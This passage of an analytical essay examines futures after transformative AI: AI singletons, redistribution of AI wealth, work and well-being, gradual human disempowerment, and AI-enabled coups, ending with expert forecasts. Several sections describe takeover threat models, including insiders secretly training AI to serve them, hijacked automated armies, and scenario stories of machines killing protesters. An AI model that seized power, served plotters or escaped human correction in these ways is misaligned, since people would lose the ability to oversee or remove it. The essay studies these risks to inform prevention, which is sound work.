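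This proposal has at least two serious difficulties. People's values might not converge, however much they learned, in which case the AI would have little to act on. And someone might reject what a wiser version of themselves would want. A devout person told that their better-informed self would be an atheist might reasonably reply that they had never asked to become that person. Yudkowsky considered giving a "last judge" one chance to review and veto the predicted outcome, which would give some protection against an obvious disaster but not against a subtle one. He later said that extrapolated volition was too complicated a goal for the first advanced AI.

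Coherent extrapolated volition describes what a ruling AI might aim at, while Bostrom's idea of a singleton concerns how it could rule. A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the most important features of the world, such as taxes and territory. It doesn't have to be an AI. A global dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world government if it were strong enough.

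Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems that rivals can't. Two countries may both prefer to build weapons slowly and carefully, but each speeds up for fear of the other. An agency above both could stop the race. It could do this without managing anyone's daily life, and an AI singleton might limit itself to preventing wars and stopping anyone from building a hostile AI. But the same power would make a singleton's errors very hard to undo.

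### How much would there be to share?

The International Monetary Fund estimated in October 2025 that the world would produce about $117 trillion in goods and services that year. Suppose AI multiplies that output by ten, the population stays at 8.2 billion, and 5 percent of the total is divided equally among everyone.

- Ten times $117 trillion is $1,170 trillion.
- 5 percent of that is $58.5 trillion.
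- Divided among 8.2 billion people, this comes to about $7,100 each a year, or $28,500 for a family of four.

The same 5 percent of today's output would be about $710 per person. A transfer of $7,100 is half the current world average income and would end extreme poverty if prices stayed the same. It is also much less than most people in rich countries live on now. If the remaining 95 percent of the future output went to the richest 1 percent, each of them would get about $13.6 million a year.

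An economy would take 116 years to grow tenfold at 2 percent a year, and about 16 years at 15.4 percent, the growth rate that Korinek and colleagues reach in their extreme scenario for the United States.

The figures depend on the assumption that $7,100 would buy what it buys today, although scarce land could keep food and rent expensive. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the transcript of a talk, calls "post-scarcity" a misnomer because even cheap resources have prices.

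### Why plenty does not share itself

Imagine an economy of ten people, one of whom owns all the capital. It produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to labour and 40 to capital. Each person earns 6 by working, so the owner gets 46 in total. Then AI takes over all the work and output rises tenfold, to 1,000. The owner gets all of it and the other nine get nothing. A 20 percent tax, divided equally, would give everyone 20, more than three times what the workers used to earn, and leave the owner with 820. The owner could easily afford this, but nothing in the economy makes it happen.

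The model that Growiec and his co-authors use shows why the owner's income grows so much. Output requires both physical capital, which includes computers and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can do. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, labour's share of income falls towards zero, as in Restrepo's model. The AI software's share shrinks too, because its owners can copy it onto any suitable machine. Hardware is then the scarce input, and its share of income approaches 100 percent.

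If income came only from capital, it would be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Many people own no capital, whereas everyone has one brain to work with. Growiec and colleagues cite estimates of the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The estimates for the United States are 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

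They compare a range of policies, and what matters most is whether a policy reaches the income from hardware.

| Policy | Effect on inequality once AI does all essential work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital: everyone gets shares | Reduces inequality of both ownership and income | People must not be able to sell or accumulate the shares |
| Tax on capital, paid out as a basic income | Reduces inequality of income only | Owners may hide capital, move it abroad or lobby against the payments |
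| State permits for building computers and robots, paid out as a dividend | Much the same as a capital tax, but harder to evade | The state has to monitor construction closely |
| Tax on consumption, paid out as a basic income | Weaker | Misses output that AI uses for purposes other than human consumption |
| Tax on land or energy, paid out as a basic income | Weaker | Natural resources now earn less than 5 percent of income |
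| Tax on the use of AI software | None in the long run | The software's share of income shrinks towards zero |

The last row may be surprising, but a tax on AI software would raise little if the software's earnings fell. Suppose that soon after full automation, AI software earns 300 of the 1,000 and hardware earns 700. A 20 percent tax on the software's earnings raises 60. If competition and copying later reduce those earnings to 10, the tax raises 2.

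Giving people shares of capital and taxing capital could provide them with the same income. In the economy of ten, everyone could own 2 percent of the capital and receive 20 from it, or one person could own everything and pay 200 in tax, enough to give each person 20. The two arrangements differ in who has to act for the payments to continue. An owner who holds all the capital has a strong reason to resist the tax every year, and the money to do so. Growiec and colleagues present this as speculation, but it seems right, and probably matters more than anything in the equations. Shares aren't safe either, because a government could confiscate them if it no longer needed its citizens.

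*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, assesses 24 policies and recommends starting with a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below some level. For example, the state might guarantee $20,000 and withdraw 50 cents for every dollar earned, so that someone who earned $10,000 would receive $15,000 from the state. This suits a period when many people still have some work. When nobody can earn a wage, everyone without capital receives the full $20,000, so the scheme becomes a basic income for them and raises the same question of who pays for it.

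Sharing across borders would be harder still. Most countries have no leading AI company to tax, and any country that taxed capital heavily on its own would give owners a reason to leave. The 5 percent transfer above would go to everyone in the world, but in 2024 rich countries gave only about a third of 1 percent of their national income as development aid.

Some owners have made voluntary promises. According to Ámbito's *Los trabajadores humanos perderán más que su salario si son reemplazados*, Anthropic announced a plan on 18 October 2026 to put 5 percent of its shares into a charitable fund that might pay people hit by economic disruption. The next day Elon Musk pledged one SpaceX share to every child in the United States. But 5 percent of a company is much less than 5 percent of world output. If the company were worth $1 trillion, 5 percent of it would provide a one-time payment of about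 $6 to each person on Earth.

### Would people live well without work?

Money might not be enough to make such a life good. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, reviews the extensive evidence about people who don't work. It finds that unemployed and retired people experience not working very differently.

Losing a job harms mental health and life satisfaction more than the lost income can explain. In Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, a study of factory closures found that the death rate of people who lost their jobs was 79 percent higher that year and still 11 percent higher 20 years later. Yet in large American surveys, more than 90 percent of retired people are satisfied with their lives. One study of people retiring found that about 70 percent felt much the same afterwards, 25 percent got worse and then recovered,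 and 5 percent steadily improved.

Choice seems to explain much of the difference. Between 20 and 30 percent of retired people feel they were forced to stop working, and their well-being declines much as it does for unemployed people. Social expectations matter too. Unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and routine stay the same, presumably because nobody expects them to have a job any more.

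This is mildly encouraging for a world in which nobody works, since there would be no employed majority to feel inferior to. It is less encouraging for the years before that, when some people would have lost their jobs for good while their neighbours still had theirs. People also would not have chosen to stop working. Retired people are an imperfect comparison too, because most of them can look back on a career.

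People also get more than pay from work. The psychologist Marie Jahoda listed daily structure, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. Between 85 and 89 percent of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept working, even though the average prize in one of the American studies was $7.2 million. Many of the Swedish winners took unpaid leave or shorter hours instead of quitting.

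In 2026 the DeepMind Institute, through which Google DeepMind publishes essays on AGI, published *What is work for?*, an essay on human well-being and the value of work. A survey with the same main title, supported by Google DeepMind, gives some idea of how many people would miss their jobs (Jacobs, 2026). It covered 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26 percent of workers valued their job mainly for the money, while a third mainly valued the work itself, 23 percent the company of others and 17 percent the status. The proportions were similar for rich and poor and for office and manual workers.

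Most of them would nevertheless leave their job if guaranteed their current salary. One in five would stay even if guaranteed 120 percent of it. The question was hypothetical, but the answers fit the behaviour of lottery winners, and both suggest that a sizeable minority would lose something a basic income could not replace. The majority who said they would leave were imagining leaving by choice, and they would have no choice if their labour became obsolete.

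According to *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026), a common reply is that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. Chan and colleagues provide some support for this. Older people who volunteer for as little as an hour or two a week tend to be healthier and more satisfied, particularly if they feel appreciated. In the Gulf states, where governments long gave most citizens secure and undemanding jobs, public employees report being happier than private ones. But these jobs pay unusually well, so the pay may explain their happiness more than the work does.

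Cowen doubts there will be any shortage of meaning. He expects leisure to increase without mass unemployment, and in Marginal Revolution's *My talk at DeepMind* (2026) he predicts that people will feel a kind of exhaustion from having too much meaning to deal with. He also says he works much harder because of AI. But he is describing a world in which many jobs still require humans, so we can't learn much from his prediction about a world in which none do.

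### When even hobbies are unnecessary

Volunteers usually help someone who needs it. If a robot could do the same work better, volunteers might no longer feel appreciated and could stop benefiting from volunteering. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers the extreme case, a "solved world" where technology can do anything physically possible.

He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people no longer need to work for money, from deep redundancy, in which they no longer need to do most other things either. Someone who no longer works might still exercise to stay fit, study to understand physics, or spend Saturday choosing curtains. In a solved world, a pill keeps them fit, a machine puts the physics into their brain, and an AI can identify the curtains they would like best. They could still do all these things themselves, but would have no practical reason to.

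Bostrom thinks a good deal would be left. People could feel intense pleasure and have experiences that were rich and interesting as well as pleasant. They could do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into a hole using only a club, so a machine that drops the ball in the hole is useless to them. And some purposes depend on other people or on tradition. If a woman wants her son to visit her, a machine can't take his place.

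The purposes that come from other people seem the strongest of these, because they don't require anyone to pretend that something matters. They also need very little wealth, and a ruler would lose almost nothing by leaving them alone. It is harder to say whether they are enough for a whole life. The lives of retired people with friends and grandchildren suggest that they might be, but these people also still do necessary work, such as cooking, mending things and looking after one another.

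### A ruler nobody can remove

Suppose a benevolent takeover goes as well as it could. Nobody is poor, sick or afraid, people spend their time as they like, and an AI decides everything important. Some people would call this a very good outcome and others a catastrophe.

The case for rule by a kind and competent AI is that it would be good for everyone living under it. Most people in history never chose their rulers, and a voter in a country of 100 million has almost no influence today. Someone living under a violent dictator would lose nothing if such an AI replaced him. AI rule might also be the only arrangement that would permanently prevent war and further attempts at takeover.

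The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the classic reason for disagreeing, though he was writing about human rulers. He argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the slave's comfort depends on the master staying kind. People in this future would likewise have every comfort but no way to protect it. Chan and colleagues note a smaller version of the problem among spouses, who can find it harder to leave an unhappy relationship if they depend on their partner for money, whereas people who depended on a singleton would have nowhere else to go.

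A defender might reply that an AI that cared about people would care about their wish to govern themselves. It could hold elections and obey the results. This would remove much of what is objectionable, and coherent extrapolated volition would require it if people's wiser selves still wanted self-government. But the AI could stop obeying whenever it liked, so Pettit's objection would still apply unless it gave up the power to take control back. Without that power, it might no longer be able to prevent wars and rival takeovers, which was the best argument for having it.

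Even someone who cares only about well-being has a reason to want a ruler they can remove. If an AI ruler's goals had a 1 percent chance of going permanently wrong each century, the chance that they would still be right after 10,000 years would be about 37 percent. People might not notice the change, because a ruler that controlled all their sources of information could also control what they thought of it. High reported happiness would therefore be weak evidence that things were going well.

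Under the definition in Grey and Segerie's textbook, this future would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would be permanently disempowered. Yet it seems a mistake to put it in the same category as extinction when the people in it have long and happy lives. Two people could agree on exactly what will happen and still give very different estimates of the chance of catastrophe, depending on how they define it. A benevolent takeover is harder to defend as a plan than as an outcome, because anyone who aimed for it would have to get the AI's goals right at the first attempt, and might produce the zookeeper instead.

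### Good, but far from the best

In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough. He separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future is if it does. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 percent, and a future in which we survive has, on average, 10 percent of the value of the best one we could realistically reach. The expected value is then 8 percent of the best. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 10 percent, while making the futures in which we survive as good as realistically possible would raise it to 80 percent. On these illustrative figures, the second improvement adds 36 times as much value as the first.

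MacAskill argues that a future without poverty, disease or war could still achieve only a tenth of what was possible, because it might have to get many separate things right and could lose much of its value by getting one wrong. People might live in comfort while relying on billions of digital minds that suffered. They might settle a few planets and leave the rest of the galaxy empty, or fill it with lives that were pleasant but shallow. If a society had to get five such things right and each mistake halved the value of its future, getting all five wrong would leave it with about 3 percent of what it could have achieved. A society can also be proud of itself while making an enormous mistake, as societies that practised slavery were.

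This depends on what makes a future valuable, and especially on how much the value of a good future should count compared with the harm of a bad one. Someone who thinks nothing important is missing once everyone alive has a good life would rate a comfortable future close to 100 percent, and most of MacAskill's gap would disappear.

The philosopher Stephen Cave also thinks that averting disaster is too modest an aim. In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), he calls for a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope" that learns from the turmoil of the twentieth century. Humility matters because the people who first decide what powerful AI should do will almost certainly be wrong about something. If humans keep or share control, their descendants may be able to correct the mistake. An AI that had taken over would have to discover the mistake itself and want to correct it.

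## What lies between war and a benign outcome?

Even without a war against AI, people could lose control of the world, and that control might not be used for their good. Governments and companies might gradually stop needing people. A few people might seize power with the help of obedient AI. Or an economy of machines might grow beside the human one and outbid it for land and energy. None of these futures requires an AI to start a war, so preventing war would not be enough to avoid them.

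### Why governments and companies serve people

Gradual disempowerment means that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, with no single seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people currently keep institutions on their side both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and without trying, because institutions can't function without them. A café sells decent coffee because its customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP in the United States.

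Taxes give governments a similar reason to look after people. Suppose a selfish government taxes all income at 30 percent, and workers earn 60 out of a national income of 100. Closing the schools and clinics would save 5 but reduce workers' earnings by a third, from 60 to 40, which would cost the government 6 in lost tax, so it keeps them open. If AI then pushed workers' earnings down to 45, the same closures would cost only 4.5 in lost tax, and the government would gain by making them. Its incentive can therefore reverse well before human labour becomes worthless.

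Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse an order or let a rebellion succeed.

| What institutions need from people | How this protects people | What could change if AI provides it |
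|---|---|---|
| Work | Workers can strike, quit or ask for more pay | Companies replace them, and they lose their main income |
| Spending | Companies make what people want | Companies earn more by supplying machines |
| Taxes | Governments gain from a healthy, educated population | Revenue comes from AI profits instead |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse to fire on a crowd | AI carries out whatever orders its makers built it to obey |
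| Officials and judges | They use their judgement, and people can question them | Laws and decisions become too complex for people to follow |

Culture depends on people too. A movement that told its members to stop eating would soon die out, and this limits how much harm an idea can do to its believers. If AI systems could write, spread and act on ideas themselves, a movement could outlive its human followers. AI systems could also test many versions of a message and find the most addictive or divisive ones faster than people learned to resist them.

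### How the losses could spread

This could happen without anyone planning it. A company whose managers check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that relies on human soldiers may fear one that does not. Expectations could speed this up. If students expect AI to take over accounting, fewer will train as accountants, which gives employers another reason to buy AI.

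Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions may not keep one another in check, because companies that no longer needed workers could influence the governments that might otherwise restrain them. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape the law and public attitudes. Companies that profited from AI could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising, win weaker rules, and use the extra profit to replace more people.

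Fixing a problem in one institution can also make people more vulnerable to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, even though the government no longer depends on them. If it regulates AI-generated media to protect public debate, officials gain power over what citizens hear. Giving voters more direct power would help restrain officials but also increase the rewards for manipulating voters.

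Kulveit and colleagues describe these links between institutions as neutral, so a healthy institution could also repair a failing one. For example, many governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising despite the industry's money. But the voters who supported those restrictions were also workers and taxpayers whom the governments needed. The argument gives good reason to think losses could spread, but doesn't establish that they would spread faster than people could repair them.

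The early stages might be pleasant. People might have more money, better public services and less crime while they made fewer and fewer of the important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make and share more elaborate work, but their cultures have little influence on the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford food or live under laws they could not understand. GDP could rise throughout, so people would get little warning from the usual economic statistics.

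### Where the comparison with oil states fits

Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government is funded mainly by income from a resource such as oil, rather than by taxes on its people's work. Such a government can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and citizens who pay little tax have less to bargain with. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position.

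The comparison is most convincing for political power. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the use of AI models, goes further, claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This seems badly overstated for Saudi Arabia and Oman, since Gulf governments have long given most of their citizens secure jobs. These citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say over who governs them, which is closer to relative disempowerment than to destitution.

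Norway is the obvious exception. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) describes it as a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, while Saudi Arabia and Oman were not, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives probably matter a great deal. This is encouraging for democracies that expect AI to replace their workers. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their government still needed them.

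Oil states still need people to run oil fields, fight wars and staff ministries, even if many come from abroad. A government with AI workers, soldiers and officials would not need anyone. The comparison therefore understates how independent a government could become, but it may overstate how likely a democratic government would be to abuse that independence.

### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would stay passive for long. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse. People who saw their jobs and influence disappearing might organise, demand restrictions or refuse to use AI. They might also act before the losses they expected, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.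 Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that could be caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, perhaps before the technology exists.

This is a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to explain why it might fail, for instance because AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew. However, resistance would not necessarily lead to a good outcome, and Jedlička expects that it could bring major social conflict. It would also get harder over time, because a general strike can't shut down a factory that no longer needs workers. Jedlička's argument is therefore a reason to expect a struggle while people still have some leverage, but a much weaker reason to expect them to regain control afterwards.

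By late 2026, the general press was covering gradual disempowerment. In September, the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* quoted David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* who now runs the nonprofit Evitable. He said people were giving AI more power as it automated more of society, and already let it make life-or-death decisions in war. The article also described businesses using AI agents to make sales calls and negotiate contracts. In October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented gradual disempowerment as possibly the hardest AI disaster to stop.

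Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that AI agents are still too unreliable for a sudden takeover, but that their unreliability makes a slower harm more likely. Waymo first ran its driverless taxis in sunny suburbs with new roads laid out on a grid, where driving was easy. He expects employers to make AI reliable in a similar way, by rebuilding human work to suit it, and this worries him more than a rebellion.

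These examples support only the early steps of the argument, in which competition and convenience encourage people to delegate. A company that lets AI make its sales calls can still reverse that decision, and governments in 2026 still needed people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

### Rule by a few people

A small group could also seize power quickly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who study the risk of AI-enabled coups, note that a coup normally takes many helpers, because soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running. If AI could do these jobs, the plotters would need far fewer helpers.

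Suppose a coup requires the help of 1,000 officers and officials, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that none of them does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only 20 people, the chance rises to 82 percent. Real people influence one another, so the first figure is too low for ordinary coups, many of which have succeeded. But replacing people with AI still reduces the number who could stop a coup.

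This could happen in several ways. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to him. Insiders at an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve them, and those systems might later run a country's army. Or a group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan its takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which draws on this work, adds that plotters could take over an automated army by hacking it.

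A group that grew rich enough might not need a coup to take power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a group that is ahead of the rest of the world on the same growth curve. The size of its advantage depends on the speed of growth. If economies double every ten years, a group that is one year ahead is only about 7 percent richer than its rivals. If they double every three months, the same lead makes it sixteen times richer. It could then make a temporary lead permanent by buying up resources, filing huge numbers of patents or shaping regulations in its own favour. In the extreme, one country, company or even person could end up with nearly all power.

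In this outcome, the AI would do only what its owners wanted, so there would be no war with it. The result would be benign only if the rulers happened to be generous. People could in some ways be worse off than under earlier dictators, who had to keep enough soldiers and workers on their side, because an AI police force would not desert.

An obedient AI would carry out a coup if its owners ordered one, so it might be better to build AI that refuses to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Governments would then have to accept armies that could disobey them, and someone would have to decide in advance which orders were illegitimate.

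There could also be little difference between such a coup and an AI takeover. Plotters who replaced their human helpers with AI would have few people left to check whether it was loyal. If the AI had goals of its own, they might have seized power on its behalf.

### An economy that does not need people

AI could also leave people poor or starving without anyone wanting to rule or harm them. Growiec and colleagues point out that managers might voluntarily let AI control a company's income because this helped the company win market share. The AI could then invest the money for itself. People in the human economy would receive none of the profits, just as if the money had gone to foreign shareholders.

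*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots become common from 2027, and people like them because they are patient, keep secrets and listen well. Many people come to see them as friends and as victims of slavery, so more and more countries give them legal rights. AI also proves better than human politicians at finding policies and avoiding scandals. At first it advises politicians who promise to do whatever it recommends, and later it runs for office itself.

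In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do almost every job. They become the world's main producers and consumers, and humans become a minority of voters. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines are more profitable than farming, so they gradually cover the farmland. People protest, but they have no economic or political power. Machines kill those who turn to violence, and most of the others starve within a few years.

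The story is meant to illustrate a possibility, and its dates look far too early. Its most doubtful step is probably that countries let robots vote in large numbers. If only humans could vote, they could still pass laws to protect farmland, at least while the authorities obeyed them. The economic part of the story is easier to defend.

Suppose a hectare of farmland feeds ten people, each with an income of $10,000 a year, and AI companies offer $20,000 a year to rent it for solar panels. To keep the land for food, each of the ten has to pay $2,000 a year. If the companies' offers double every two years and people's incomes stay the same, the rent will exceed their income in less than five years. If their incomes also double every two years, the rent will stay at a fifth of their income.

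Someone who owned the hectare could also refuse to rent it out. So the people in most danger would be those who owned nothing and those who could no longer enforce their property rights. Growiec and colleagues mention another way out, in which the AI economy might operate entirely in space, though it would probably have to start on Earth.

Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy covers every way in which AI could be involved in killing all or nearly all humans. They divide these events according to who, if anyone, intended to kill:

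- nobody, as in the story of the robots
- a state
- another institution, such as a company
- one person or a small group
- an AI

Any such event falls into at least one category, and they assign it to the first that fits.

Their examples for states and companies are wars among humans. In one, robots make countries self-sufficient, so international trade declines and each country has less to lose from fighting. Governments programme huge drone fleets to retaliate automatically if an enemy crosses certain lines. One violation leads to another until a world war kills almost everyone. In the other, robotics companies become strong enough to defend themselves and fight their own governments, and one company releases a lethal pathogen.

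So even among futures in which everyone dies, a war that AI chooses to fight is only one possibility. The taxonomy includes no estimate of how likely each category is, so we can't conclude that such a war is unlikely. It also excludes extinction through falling birth rates and futures in which people survive without power, such as a permanent dictatorship.

### Votes and shares

The most common reply to the worry about gradual disempowerment is that people would keep their legal rights even if nobody needed their work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, argues in response that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

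In a democracy, people who lost their jobs would keep their votes, which would protect them at first because they could use them to demand a share of the new wealth. But a vote has an effect only if the people or machines that carry out the law respect the result. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant. The choice between politicians would then matter less.

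Shares would give people an income, although most people own few or none, but they might not preserve anyone's influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of them stayed wealthy for a long time afterwards, so the example gives more reason to worry about losing control than about losing a comfortable life.

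Votes and shares are probably most valuable together and early on. While governments still needed their support, voters could make sure that everyone owned shares, and shareholders would then have money to defend their votes. Neither would help much against a group that controlled an AI army.

### Charity in a very rich world

Another reply is that keeping people alive would cost almost nothing in a much richer world. If food costs $1,000 per person each year, feeding 8.2 billion people would cost $8.2 trillion, about 7 percent of the world's current output. If output grew tenfold and food prices stayed the same, that share would fall to 0.7 percent, so one person who received 1 percent of the world's income could pay for everyone's food.

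This is a strong argument against expecting mass starvation while humans still own most of the wealth, because only a few owners would have to care. It is weaker if machines compete for farmland. If the price of food also rose tenfold, feeding everyone would again cost 7 percent of output. A donor could solve this by buying farmland early and reserving it for food, as long as the law still protected that land.

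If AI controlled the economy, charity would require at least some AI systems to care about people. It would not restore anyone's power, since people who lived on it would be like Pettit's slave with a kind master.

### AI that warns and advises people

The strongest reply to the case for gradual disempowerment is that people would have very good advice. If AI is honest and wants what its users want, someone could ask whether a new law would leave people powerless in 20 years and get a better answer than any human expert could give. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing "AI delegates" that would represent people's interests and keep up with the competition that was replacing people, which might give an ordinary citizen a better lobbyist than any company has today.

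But they argue that making each AI do what its designers want would not be enough. Every system could follow its instructions while the overall result moved further from what people wanted. A manager might learn from an AI adviser that replacing all human judgement was bad for society, but do it anyway because a competitor would.

AI could help with that problem too, by negotiating an agreement between competitors and checking that they kept it. Such agreements already exist without AI, for instance in treaties and safety laws, and better negotiators would presumably make more of them possible. So this reply seems strong if good advisers are widely available before people lose the power to act on their advice. It is much weaker if a few companies own all the advisers and can influence their recommendations, or if countries trust one another too little to agree on anything.

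### Economic policy and control

A dictatorship with obedient AI might last for centuries, and people might live in comfort without power for just as long. In the very long run, these futures could still turn out to be stages on the way to war or a benign outcome. A dictator might eventually lose control to AI or become generous, and an economy that neglected people might end up killing those who resisted, as it does in Critch and Tsimerman's story. But anyone who planned only for war and for a benevolent AI would miss the period in which people could still change course.

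In that period, economic policy would be one of the main ways to keep control. The argument that jobs are a secondary concern assumes that whoever controls AI determines what everyone else receives. In gradual disempowerment and neglect, people instead lose their economic value first, and then lose control because governments and companies no longer need them. Grace's claim that unemployment and extinction are often the same event is similar, but these two scenarios don't require AI to have goals of its own that conflict with ours.

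*Position* argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The same risk is a reason to give people shares rather than benefits, because a government could stop paying benefits more easily than it could take shares away.

Economic policy would do less to prevent a coup. Plotters would need AI to replace soldiers, police and senior officials, which could happen while teachers, builders and nurses still had jobs and the unemployment rate looked normal.

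## How likely is each outcome?

Two people can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent but disagree about how likely superhuman AI is to arrive and how dangerous it would be. One might be certain that it will arrive and think it has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The other might give it only a 20 percent chance of arriving, but a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If superhuman AI did arrive, the first person's estimate would stay at 10 percent and the second's would rise to 50 percent.

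It therefore helps to estimate how likely human labour is to become obsolete separately from how likely each outcome would be if it did. A single figure for "the risk from AI" usually mixes the two.

### Would paid work end at all?

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked several groups how they expected AI to affect the American economy. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample contained 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or in policy, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts (3 percent) finished the survey, which took about eight hours on average, so the expert results may not represent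 experts in general.

The survey described three scenarios for how capable AI might be by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance, superforecasters 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent.

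The main measure of employment was labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It stood at 62.6 percent in January 2025. The median economist expected it to fall to 58.3 percent by 2050, or to 55 percent if the rapid scenario came true. Superforecasters expected 54.6 percent in that scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or about 10 million jobs, to AI, and the rest to ageing and other trends.

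So the typical economist expects the workforce to keep most of its present size through 2050, two decades after AI overtakes people at most tasks. Many explained their economic growth forecasts by pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will crash below subsistence within 20 years, which would be a far more sudden change.

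The medians leave out much of the uncertainty. The researchers pooled the economists' full range of forecasts for the rapid scenario and found about a 14 percent chance of participation falling below 45 percent by 2050. Multiplying this by the scenario's own 14 percent chance gives about a 2 percent chance of both. The total chance of such a fall should be higher, because AI could reach the scenario's level of capability after 2030.

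These forecasts also concern AI that does most tasks, not all of them. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep growing until machines can do almost everything, and then collapse. The economists could therefore be right about the rapid scenario and still worry too little about full automation. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. If that is right, better forecasts of AI progress would leave much of their disagreement unresolved.

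### Dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts' median forecast for it was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Combining the experts' figures gives very roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

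The panel's definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. But the AI need not do any physical work, and it may cost up to five times as much as a human. An accountant whose replacement cost five times her salary would probably keep her job. AGI in this sense could therefore arrive well before human labour was obsolete.

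Some evidence also suggests that the panel underestimates how fast AI will improve. The research group METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

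A separate series of surveys covers labour obsolescence more directly. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the future four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, and published the newest results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers saw a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In 2016 they had given 2061 as the year. But they said it would not be possible to automate every *occupation* until 2098.

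The two dates are hard to reconcile. A job consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Yet a change of wording moves the answer by 56 years, and the researchers who ran the survey say they don't know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. Quoting only one of the dates can make labour obsolescence seem either imminent or remote.

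### What experts say about catastrophe

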